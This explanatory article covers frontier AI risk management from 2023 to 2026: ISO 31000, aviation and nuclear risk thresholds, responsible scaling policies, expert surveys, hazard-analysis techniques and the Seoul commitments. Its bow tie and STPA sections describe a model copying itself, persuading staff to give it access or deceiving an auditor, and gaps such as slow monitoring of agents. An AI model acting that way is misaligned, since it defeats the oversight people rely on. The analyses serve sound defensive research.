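# Risk-management researchers and frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

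## Risk management in dangerous industries, and what AI developers did in 2023

Frontier AI risk management is the attempt to control severe harms from the most capable general-purpose AI models with methods that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries developed over decades. These harms include large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over the models. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of these models, and in 2023 they largely wrote their own safety rules. From that year, a small community of think tanks, nonprofits and university centres argued that developers should state how much risk they accept, estimate how much they are creating, and show that the estimate is below the accepted level. Parts of that programme now appear in international commitments, in law and in the developers'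 own policies, though it is harder to establish how much of this resulted from the community's work.

### The risk-management cycle

Most of the community's vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a 16-page set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization for organisations of any size or trade. Nobody can certify a company against it, so a developer's claim to follow it proves little. A third edition had reached committee draft by 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts the 2018 edition's structure for AI and goes through it stage by stage.

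Before estimating any risk, the organisation decides which system it is assessing, who will use it and where, and how much risk is acceptable. An engineering team might set a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws would have to decide at this stage how much damage from cyberattacks, and at what likelihood, would rule out releasing it. The order matters because a company that sets these criteria after seeing the results can always set them just above what it found.

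The next step is identification, in which the team lists the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the consequences. For the developer in the example, the source is the model's skill with code, one possible event is a criminal group's attack on a hospital, and one control is the model's training to refuse requests to help with such attacks. This list is hard to complete for a general-purpose model because it has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not go through misuse scenarios systematically.

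Analysis then estimates how likely each risk is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, the organisation compares these estimates with its criteria and decides whether to accept the risk or treat it. Treatment here could mean stronger refusals, identity checks on customers or no release at all. The organisation then evaluates the risk that remains, called the residual risk, and continues treatment until it meets the criteria. Monitoring, review, record-keeping and consultation continue throughout. A risk accepted in March may become unacceptable by June if attackers have learned to get round the refusals.

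ISO 31000 covers every kind of risk an organisation faces, so it defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good, so a product launch that might earn double the forecast carries risk in this sense. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 guide to the safety aspects of standards, defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm.

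A developer that insures itself against lawsuits over a cyberattack has treated its risk under the definition of risk in ISO 31000, because the insurance protects its own objectives, but not under the one in Guide 51, because the hospital is as exposed as before. Ziosi and colleagues follow Guide 51 here and leave transferring and accepting risk out of their account of mitigation, because neither reduces harm.

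### What a numerical limit looks like

Neither definition includes a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In some industries the regulator sets one, and the community most often cites examples from aviation and nuclear power.

American rules for large aircraft require that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all flight controls, and it is catastrophic if it would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on meeting these rules, puts "extremely improbable" at an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour, or less. Less harmful conditions may be more probable, up to the order of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which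 might kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which involves distress and possibly injuries.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure by working down from a target for the whole aircraft. Take one accident caused by system failure per 10 million flight-hours as the most that is tolerable, and suppose that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident:

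10⁻⁷ accidents per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer can confirm the number by flying. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. In one FAA example, two failures have probabilities of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ on a 2.5-hour flight, which multiply to give a 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ probability of both. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers separately look for anything that could cause both at once, such as a fire, a maintenance error or a shared design flaw.

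The billion-hour figure is guidance without the force of law, and the FAA will consider other ways of showing compliance. Meeting the number is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can still happen. The agency does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by flight crews and mechanics. For emergency evacuation equipment, it could not define scenarios with meaningful probabilities, so it asks for particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. These limits are directly relevant to AI, because much of the feared harm depends on what people decide to do with a model.

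The nuclear figure, by contrast, came out of an effort by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to define how safe a reactor should be, which began after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC published safety goals in 1986. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff to its commissioners, gives the quantities. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of such a death from all other accidents. The same fraction applies to cancer deaths in the surrounding population. Checking a plant against those goals means predicting what happens after the fuel melts, which is highly variable. In June 1990 the commissioners therefore approved an intermediate measure, the core-damage frequency, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year.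 At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one core-damage accident per century.

The estimate for a given plant comes from probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes this as a structured way to work out how likely serious events such as fires and system failures are, and what each would lead to. The benchmark is not a legal limit, since Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, describes the safety goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain". The NRC's staff used the benchmark to screen proposed safety upgrades for existing plants and to examine changes that operators requested to the terms of their licences.

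Travers reports that at a 1999 workshop, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the risk assessments were valid and feared that revised goals would be used to relax the rules. The fear was reasonable, since an operator can use a low estimate to argue for fewer requirements. The NRC has since gone further in this direction with Part 53, its licensing framework of March 2026, which gives reactor designers more flexibility on the basis of risk analyses.

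In both industries a public authority chose the figure. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan finds that government agencies commonly do the same in food and pharmaceuticals, where developers must demonstrate safety and inspectors check afterwards. AI, by contrast, Özcan finds to be mostly self-governed, with loosely defined warning signs and responses.

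The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, records two doubts about whether such figures can carry over to AI. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there is little accident data, and they are general-purpose, so nobody can list their uses in advance. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That reply answers the first doubt better than the second, because a reactor has a single purpose.

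### Responsible scaling

In 2023, AI developers adopted an idea from ARC Evals, a nonprofit team, later renamed METR, that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The team proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy" stating what level of capability the developer could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or enlarging its models until those protections improved.

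ARC Evals wanted five things in such a policy. The developer would specify which test results would show further scaling to be unsafe, and what protections it needs up to that point. It would commit to a testing schedule that catches early warning signs, pause if a model passes the limit before the protections are ready, and let outsiders check whether it has kept its commitments. The appeal was partly political, because people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the dangers remote could both, in principle, accept a pause that depended on evidence. ARC Evals also hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a trial run for regulation.

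Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Level 3 required tighter security around the model and stronger barriers to misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put these in place in time. It also promised to test models during training each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. "Safety framework" has since become the general name for these documents.

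The developers' policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits stated as something a model can do. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities work with risk thresholds, which are limits stated as the likelihood of a given harm. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a developer's capability threshold is "the model can break into a simulated hospital network without human help". If its newest model does so, it has crossed the threshold, and the policy calls for identity checks on customers.

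Now suppose the developer also has a risk threshold that allows its model to cause at most one additional successful attack on a hospital in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. Each year, one in 100,000 of the model's million users tries such an attack, making 10 attempts. The model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, so it adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, four times the limit. Identity checks that turn away nine in ten attackers would reduce this to 0.02 and make the release acceptable, but checks that turn away only half would reduce it to 0.1, which is still above the limit.

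The model's capability is identical in all three versions. With a capability threshold, the developer knows when to act but not whether the action was enough. However, the developer can test for the capability now, while every input to the risk calculation is a guess about people it doesn't know. One compromise is to derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold, and GovAI, a British research institute, argued for something close to this in 2024. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, had already criticized responsible scaling in the autumn of 2023 as a poor substitute for established risk management.

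### The groups, and the evidence for their influence

These two belong to a small community whose members often write together. For instance, the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues has authors from three of the groups below.

| Group | Base | Kind of body | First main work on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) | United Kingdom | Nonprofit research institute | Survey of experts on safety practices, 2023 |
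| SaferAI | Paris | Nonprofit | Critique of responsible scaling, 2023 |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Berkeley, California | University research centre | Standards profile for general-purpose AI, 2023 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford | University research programme | Comparison of AI practice with established standards, 2025 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | Think tank | Comparison of AI with four other industries, undated |

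All of these groups want to change what governments and companies do, and there are four kinds of evidence that they have done so, which vary greatly in strength. The strongest is a named role in drafting, where an official list shows a group's researcher as chair, author or member of the working group. This proves that the researcher had access, but seldom shows which sentences they wrote. A citation in the official text proves that the drafters knew the work and were willing to rely on it, but drafters can also add a citation to support a decision they have already made. Statutes rarely cite research, so a missing citation in a law is only weak evidence that the research had no influence.

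A group's own claim of influence is weaker evidence. Its staff may know about private meetings, but they also have an incentive to impress funders. Similar wording is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. If a summit declaration and a think-tank paper both mention risk identification, risk evaluation and residual risk, the drafters may have read the paper, or both documents may draw on ISO 31000. The similarity becomes meaningful only when the documents share something they are unlikely to have taken from a third source, such as an unusual definition or a particular number.

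## GovAI's 2023 survey and its review of risk assessment techniques

Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework, GovAI surveyed experts on what developers should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements to 92 experts and received 51 responses, which they reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The statements were about "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs.

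Each statement recommended a practice for these companies, such as hiring outsiders to attack a model before its release. Respondents rated their agreement from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). They had to rate 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. The researchers drew the list from what companies already did or had announced, the literature, and conversations with colleagues.

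The researchers chose experts by picking sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and job. Of those who replied, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, with some people counted in more than one sector.

### What the experts agreed on

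A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was the statement that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, which 42 percent supported. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98 percent) agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a powerful model, and none disagreed. Tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits each also had the support of 50 respondents. Forty-eight (94 percent) supported risk assessment before training, and three disagreed.

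Forty-four respondents agreed that companies should publish their views on the risks of AGI, including how much risk they are willing to take in developing it. Almost all respondents wanted companies to assess risk, but only 57 percent agreed that companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework (the statement gave ISO 31000 as an example). A quarter answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement, and the researchers suspect that many had never come across such frameworks.

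The percentages describe only these 51 people, not AI experts in general, because the researchers chose whom to invite and, as they acknowledge, probably favoured people they knew. The survey was partly of the researchers' own community. Of the 33 respondents who allowed GovAI to publish their names, one listed GovAI as his affiliation, and two others, Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, were writing Berkeley's standards profile for general-purpose AI. Schuett and colleagues suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and specialists from aviation and nuclear power, who would be better placed to judge whether methods from their fields suit AI.

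The statements were also easy to agree with, since they mentioned neither cost nor timing. Someone who wants a two-page memo before each release and someone who wants a year of independent review could both "strongly agree" with pre-deployment risk assessment. The survey is better evidence that company staff did not object to these practices in principle than that they agreed on what the practices should involve. Their support was weaker for practices that would constrain the company. They averaged 1.36 on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, against 1.91 for everyone else, and 0.55 against 1.23 on notifying a government before deployment. Neither difference was statistically significant in so small a sample.

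The researchers also report that company staff agreed more overall than academics did, with mean scores of 1.54 and 1.16. This finding deserves little weight, because averaging the paper's own results for each statement gives both groups a mean between 1.4 and 1.5.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Several statements concerned who inside a company should be responsible for risk. Around 80 percent of those who answered wanted a risk committee on the board and a chief risk officer, and 86 percent wanted an internal audit team. Schuett and colleagues define internal audit as a team that assesses whether the company's risk management works, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board. They found no public sign that any of the companies had these structures.

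Schuett has also proposed that AI developers adopt the "three lines of defence", a model common in banking, and one survey respondent suggested it too. In the first line, the teams that build and release a product manage the risks of their own work. In the second, risk and compliance specialists set the methods and challenge the teams' judgements. The third line is internal audit.

For example, a developer might train a new model that is good at finding software flaws. The team that trained it estimates how much it would help criminals attack hospitals. The risk specialists check the estimate and compare it with the company's criteria. Some months later, the auditors examine whether the specialists saw all the test results and whether an executive overruled them. The auditors need to be able to report directly to the board, because that executive could suppress their findings if they reported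 to him. This arrangement is limited because auditors can confirm that everyone followed the procedure even when the procedure overlooks the danger.

### Ten techniques from other industries

The survey left open how a company should carry out a risk assessment. Koessler and Schuett (2023) addressed that question in July in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They started with the techniques in IEC 31010, the standard on risk assessment that accompanies ISO 31000, and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They dropped techniques that apply only to business risks or do not account for rare catastrophes. They favoured those that can handle interacting causes, combine the views of different specialists and help anticipate unprecedented events.

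| Step | Technique | What the company does | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identify | Fishbone method | Works back from a harm to its causes by asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Identify | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories, which exposes gaps | Strongly recommended |
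| Analyse | Causal mapping | Draws how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Analyse | Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event changes the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Analyse | Bow tie analysis | Maps the controls before and after an undesired event | Recommended |
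| Analyse | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways in which a system of controls could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluate | Checklists | Gives staff set questions for routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluate | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices but warn that the results depend on how finely a company divides its risks. A matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and a risk's position on it determines its priority. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a major cyberattack at 10 percent, which its matrix marks for treatment. If it splits the same risk into ten kinds of attack at 1 percent each, all ten may fall in the part of the grid that requires no treatment. Koessler and Schuett therefore ask for a consistent level of detail. For catastrophes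 whose likelihood nobody can estimate, they suggest rating the company's vulnerability instead.

Their list omits the fault tree, which is standard in aviation and nuclear power. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. The FAA's calculation for two failures on one flight amounts to a very small fault tree. Two other researchers had recommended fault trees for AI in 2017, but Koessler and Schuett thought the technique too simple on its own. Each event in a fault tree either happens or does not, and causation runs in only one direction. Competition between companies, for example, encourages hasty releases, which in turn increase competition, and a fault tree cannot represent that loop.

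The objection is less decisive than it sounds, because the review itself describes the fishbone method as a special type of fault tree and the bow tie as a fault tree joined to an event tree, its forward-looking counterpart. The review keeps both methods for their other merits and lists their simplicity as a major limitation.

The review left out many methods for assessing hardware reliability, on the assumption that broken equipment matters much less to catastrophic AI risk than to aircraft safety. It also excluded methods for making people reliable at routine tasks, because it identified no routine task at an AI company where an employee's mistake could cause a catastrophe. It called for reconsidering the hardware methods if, among other things, companies began using one AI system to keep a dangerous one in check, and the human-reliability methods if employees had to oversee such a system.

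### A bow tie for a model that copies itself

A bow tie diagram has an undesired event as its knot, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. Controls that make the event less likely stand between the causes and the knot, and controls that limit the damage stand between the knot and the consequences. One of the examples in Koessler and Schuett is a model that copies itself during or just after training, and its contents can be set out like this:

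| Causes | Preventive controls | Central event | Reactive controls | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has access to its training software or to additional hardware | Isolation from other networks | The model copies itself | Automated detection of copies | Nobody notices, or staff cannot tell whether they have found every copy |
| The model persuades someone to give it access | Approval by several people | | Physical access controls and an incident response plan | Copies escape the off switch |

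The team checks along each row whether every cause has a control and whether the control would work. More elaborate versions also list what could weaken a control. For example, colleagues might approve each other's access requests without reading them, and the team could respond with spot checks.

In this example, access controls appear on both sides of the knot. An employee whom the model has won over might be able to remove both the barriers that prevent copying and those that contain the copies, so two layers of protection could fail for one reason. Aviation engineers search separately for such common causes, but a bow tie treats each line as independent. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the technique ignores interactions and often records what a team already knows. They recommend it because it is quick and focuses attention on controls.

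### Asking experts, and analysing whole systems

The Delphi technique produces estimates of likelihood, which a bow tie leaves out. A company sends questions to a panel, whose members answer separately and give their reasons. It then circulates the answers without names, and members may revise their own. The process typically takes two to four rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for members to follow a good argument rather than defer to a senior colleague. Before training a model, a developer could use the method to estimate the chance that particular dangerous abilities will emerge.

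The evidence for the Delphi technique's accuracy is best for near-term forecasts and for quantities that can be checked later. On these, it usually does better than an average of individual guesses or an ordinary group discussion. For long-term forecasts, Koessler and Schuett found one study, in which a panel on the American mental health profession was right about 14 of 18 scenarios over 30 years. Neither result is much evidence of how well the technique would predict unprecedented catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett warn against taking its answers at face value. SaferAI later used a Delphi-style procedure in its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

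System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or too long or short. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case. In one aviation example, wheel-speed signals may briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the two brake controllers then incorrectly determine what the aircraft is doing.

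Koessler and Schuett gave STPA their weakest endorsement. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other methods, but Koessler and Schuett noted that this is disputed and that it may find different causes rather than more. Because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, they advised companies to start with bow ties and save STPA for complicated problems.

The researchers wrote that the ten techniques "will not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks, and that companies would also need methods made for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They assumed that a company had already decided how much risk to accept, and left how it should decide this to later research. A company could therefore apply all ten techniques carefully and still have no agreed level of risk at which to stop.

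### STPA applied to frontier AI

Two years later, there was little sign that developers had followed the advice. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Companies may use methods they do not publish, so this is stronger evidence about the documents than about what companies do.

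Mylius, then a fellow at GovAI, tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The sketch concerned an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak confidential code. He identified six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, then traced one hazard to its causes. In one scenario, the security team detects a leak but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the team has no authority to overrule them. A test of the model alone would be unlikely to reveal this problem, which lies in the company's chain of command. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

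The exercise shows that STPA can be used on such a system. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives, because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He proposes a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat at a real developer, compare the results with the company's existing list of risks, and record the cost. There is a precedent at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

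In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They cite Koessler and Schuett when setting aside fault trees and bow ties, although the 2023 review recommended bow ties more strongly than STPA. They set these diagrams aside because they assume an identifiable triggering event, and people might lose control of an AI system gradually.

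Using STPA, they found that an order to shut the agent down could be correct but come too late, because the alarm was slow to arrive or the company was slow to decide. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes in its monitoring of internal coding agents, which is too long to stop a harmful change that an agent completes in five minutes.

One of the related methods checks a planned system of controls for gaps. It showed that the public documents name someone who can widen a model's internal use before a full audit but nobody who can narrow it, though companies may well have such a person without saying so. The other method looks at how ordinary work varies. It revealed a danger when a company upgrades its agent overnight and keeps monitors calibrated to the previous model.

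OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI models to monitor their internal agents, and employees review some of the cases the monitors flag. This is close to the situation in which Koessler and Schuett wanted the excluded methods to be reconsidered.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the problems occur at a real company. Other analysts could draw the system differently and reach other results. The team also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. They declined to rank the hazards because data on frequency and consequences are not public. Without those data, nobody can compare the hazards with a stated risk tolerance. The team leaves that work to people inside a developer who can see its incident histories and monitoring records.

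## The Seoul summit commitments of May 2024

Koessler and Schuett did not say how much risk a developer should accept. Within months, governments asked companies to set limits of some kind, first in a British guidance paper and then at a summit in Seoul.

### The UK paper of October 2023

The UK hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, and asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. A minister later told the UK Parliament that seven had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 27 October, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such a policy might contain. The guide listed nine processes, and the government stressed that it was not telling any company to adopt them.

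The first was "responsible capability scaling", which closely follows ARC Evals' idea. The government called the limits "risk thresholds" and added that a company should reassess the residual risk after putting safeguards in place. It said the tests should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also suggested lower buffer thresholds to trigger action before a company overshot a limit.

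It also recommended risk acceptance criteria. A company might accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, which comes from other industries, the company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

These "risk thresholds" were vaguer than those in nuclear power. The government tied them to dangerous capabilities. In its example, a company wants to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, but the government gave no figure for "significantly".

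The government thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The list included GovAI and the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals, but not SaferAI or Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. One of the paper's seven footnotes cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose first author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. The footnote supports a remark about training data, not thresholds.

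### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses.

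Under clause I, companies assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They have to consider both what the model can do and how well their safeguards work.

Under Clause II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It explains how it chose the thresholds, monitors how close its models are to them, and gives specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

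In clauses III and IV, companies promise to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds and what they will do if a model's risks reach them. They will develop and deploy the model further only if they judge the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

If a developer's identity checks turned away too few attackers to keep hospital attacks within its limit, the developer would therefore have to find better safeguards or stop. The promise covers development as well as release, so it also applies to a model that the company uses only internally or that thieves might steal.

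The remaining clauses are looser. Companies will keep improving their methods, take account of international standards, and assign roles and resources to the work. The mention of international standards is the closest the commitments come to endorsing established risk management. Companies will also publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They will explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their risks, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders do. Companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

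### What the text leaves open

Each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories promised to seek input from "trusted actors", a term they did not define. They did not promise to get approval, so a company could keep a threshold that its home government objected to. The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories appointed nobody to judge whether a threshold is strict enough.

The commitments also left open what a threshold should measure. A closing definition allows thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting, or other risk factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A capability threshold can therefore satisfy the commitments, even if it doesn't include a number.

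Companies have used this freedom. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, security met the test for AI Safety Level 3 if it made the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the policy's tests for safeguards as qualitative. The Frontier Model Forum, which frontier developers founded, gives the industry's explanation in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society but considers them hard to implement at present, because reliable estimates of risk are difficult to produce.

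Clause IV is hard to apply to capability thresholds. Under the clause, the developer assesses whether the residual risk is below the threshold, but safeguards such as identity checks can reduce risk without changing what the model can do. The developer must therefore either estimate the risk or define the threshold as a combination of capability and safeguards, such as "this capability without adequate identity checks". The closing definition permits both. A developer that chooses the combination also decides what counts as adequate, and never has to state how much risk it accepts.

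### What the governments promised

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a separate statement. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described it as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". That phrase does not appear in the statement, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but did not promise to agree on any thresholds.

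The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not estimate how likely either was to cause harm. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the level at which risk becomes severe. The companies had promised to set thresholds only for "severe" risks, so unless governments agree on that level, each company decides both which risks are severe and which of those are intolerable.

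### From Seoul to Paris

Four more companies joined before the Paris summit, for a total of 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them on 7 February as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows who had published a framework by about March 2025:

| Published | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
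| Related document | IBM (summary of existing practices), Samsung (framework for AI on devices) | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia |

By the end of 2025, METR had added Nvidia, bringing the total to 12 of 20. The other six companies in the bottom row, including all three Chinese signatories, still had no framework.

The commitments required more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that ten of the first 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component, including Meta and xAI, which had published documents. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group found every company's risk thresholds vague. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a matching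 count from a civil-society tracker, in which six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

In autumn 2024, the OECD, GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative surveyed experts about thresholds for advanced AI systems. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, rating their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports that respondents disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43). The Seoul commitments come close to that arrangement, since outside input cannot bind the company. Respondents preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08).

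Respondents were less sure what a threshold should look like. They leaned towards numerical or semi-numerical thresholds (0.62), but about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. On whether breaching a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, the average response was zero, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to how unreliable current risk estimates are. Respondents also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

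The survey may overstate support for thresholds, because the researchers never asked respondents directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool. It also provided evidence for a proposal without making one. When the results came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, the researchers were still unsure which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

At the summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from nuclear power and aviation together with Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. The OECD does not report that they agreed on any threshold. Participants noticed that developers were already setting capability thresholds for largely the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Some warned against groupthink, and against applying one standard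 to every danger when there is far more evidence about cybercrime than about autonomous AI.

Several participants found it hard to convert risk thresholds into capability thresholds. Developers do this in different ways because they are unsure how to model the steps from a capability to a harm. Two companies could therefore accept the same level of risk and still stop at different capabilities. Participants also cautioned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. A phrase such as "significantly increases the risk" hides that judgement at least as well, though, and is harder to check.

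### The India summit

The UK, which had led the work on thresholds, did not sign the Paris summit's declaration, and neither did the United States, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China were among the 89 countries and international organisations that endorsed a declaration.

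The wider agreement came as the organising theme moved away from AI safety and towards the spread and adoption of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Companies made new voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts two of them. Neither deals with intolerable risk. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), one concerns understanding how people use AI, to inform policy on matters such as jobs, and the other concerns testing models in more languages and contexts.

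These accounts of the New Delhi summit mention no shared threshold. Twenty-one months after Seoul, governments do not appear to have agreed on one, or even published the proposals the ministers had hoped to consider in Paris. Work on binding duties had meanwhile moved to legislatures and regulators, most notably with the EU's Code of Practice of 2025.

### Who shaped the commitments

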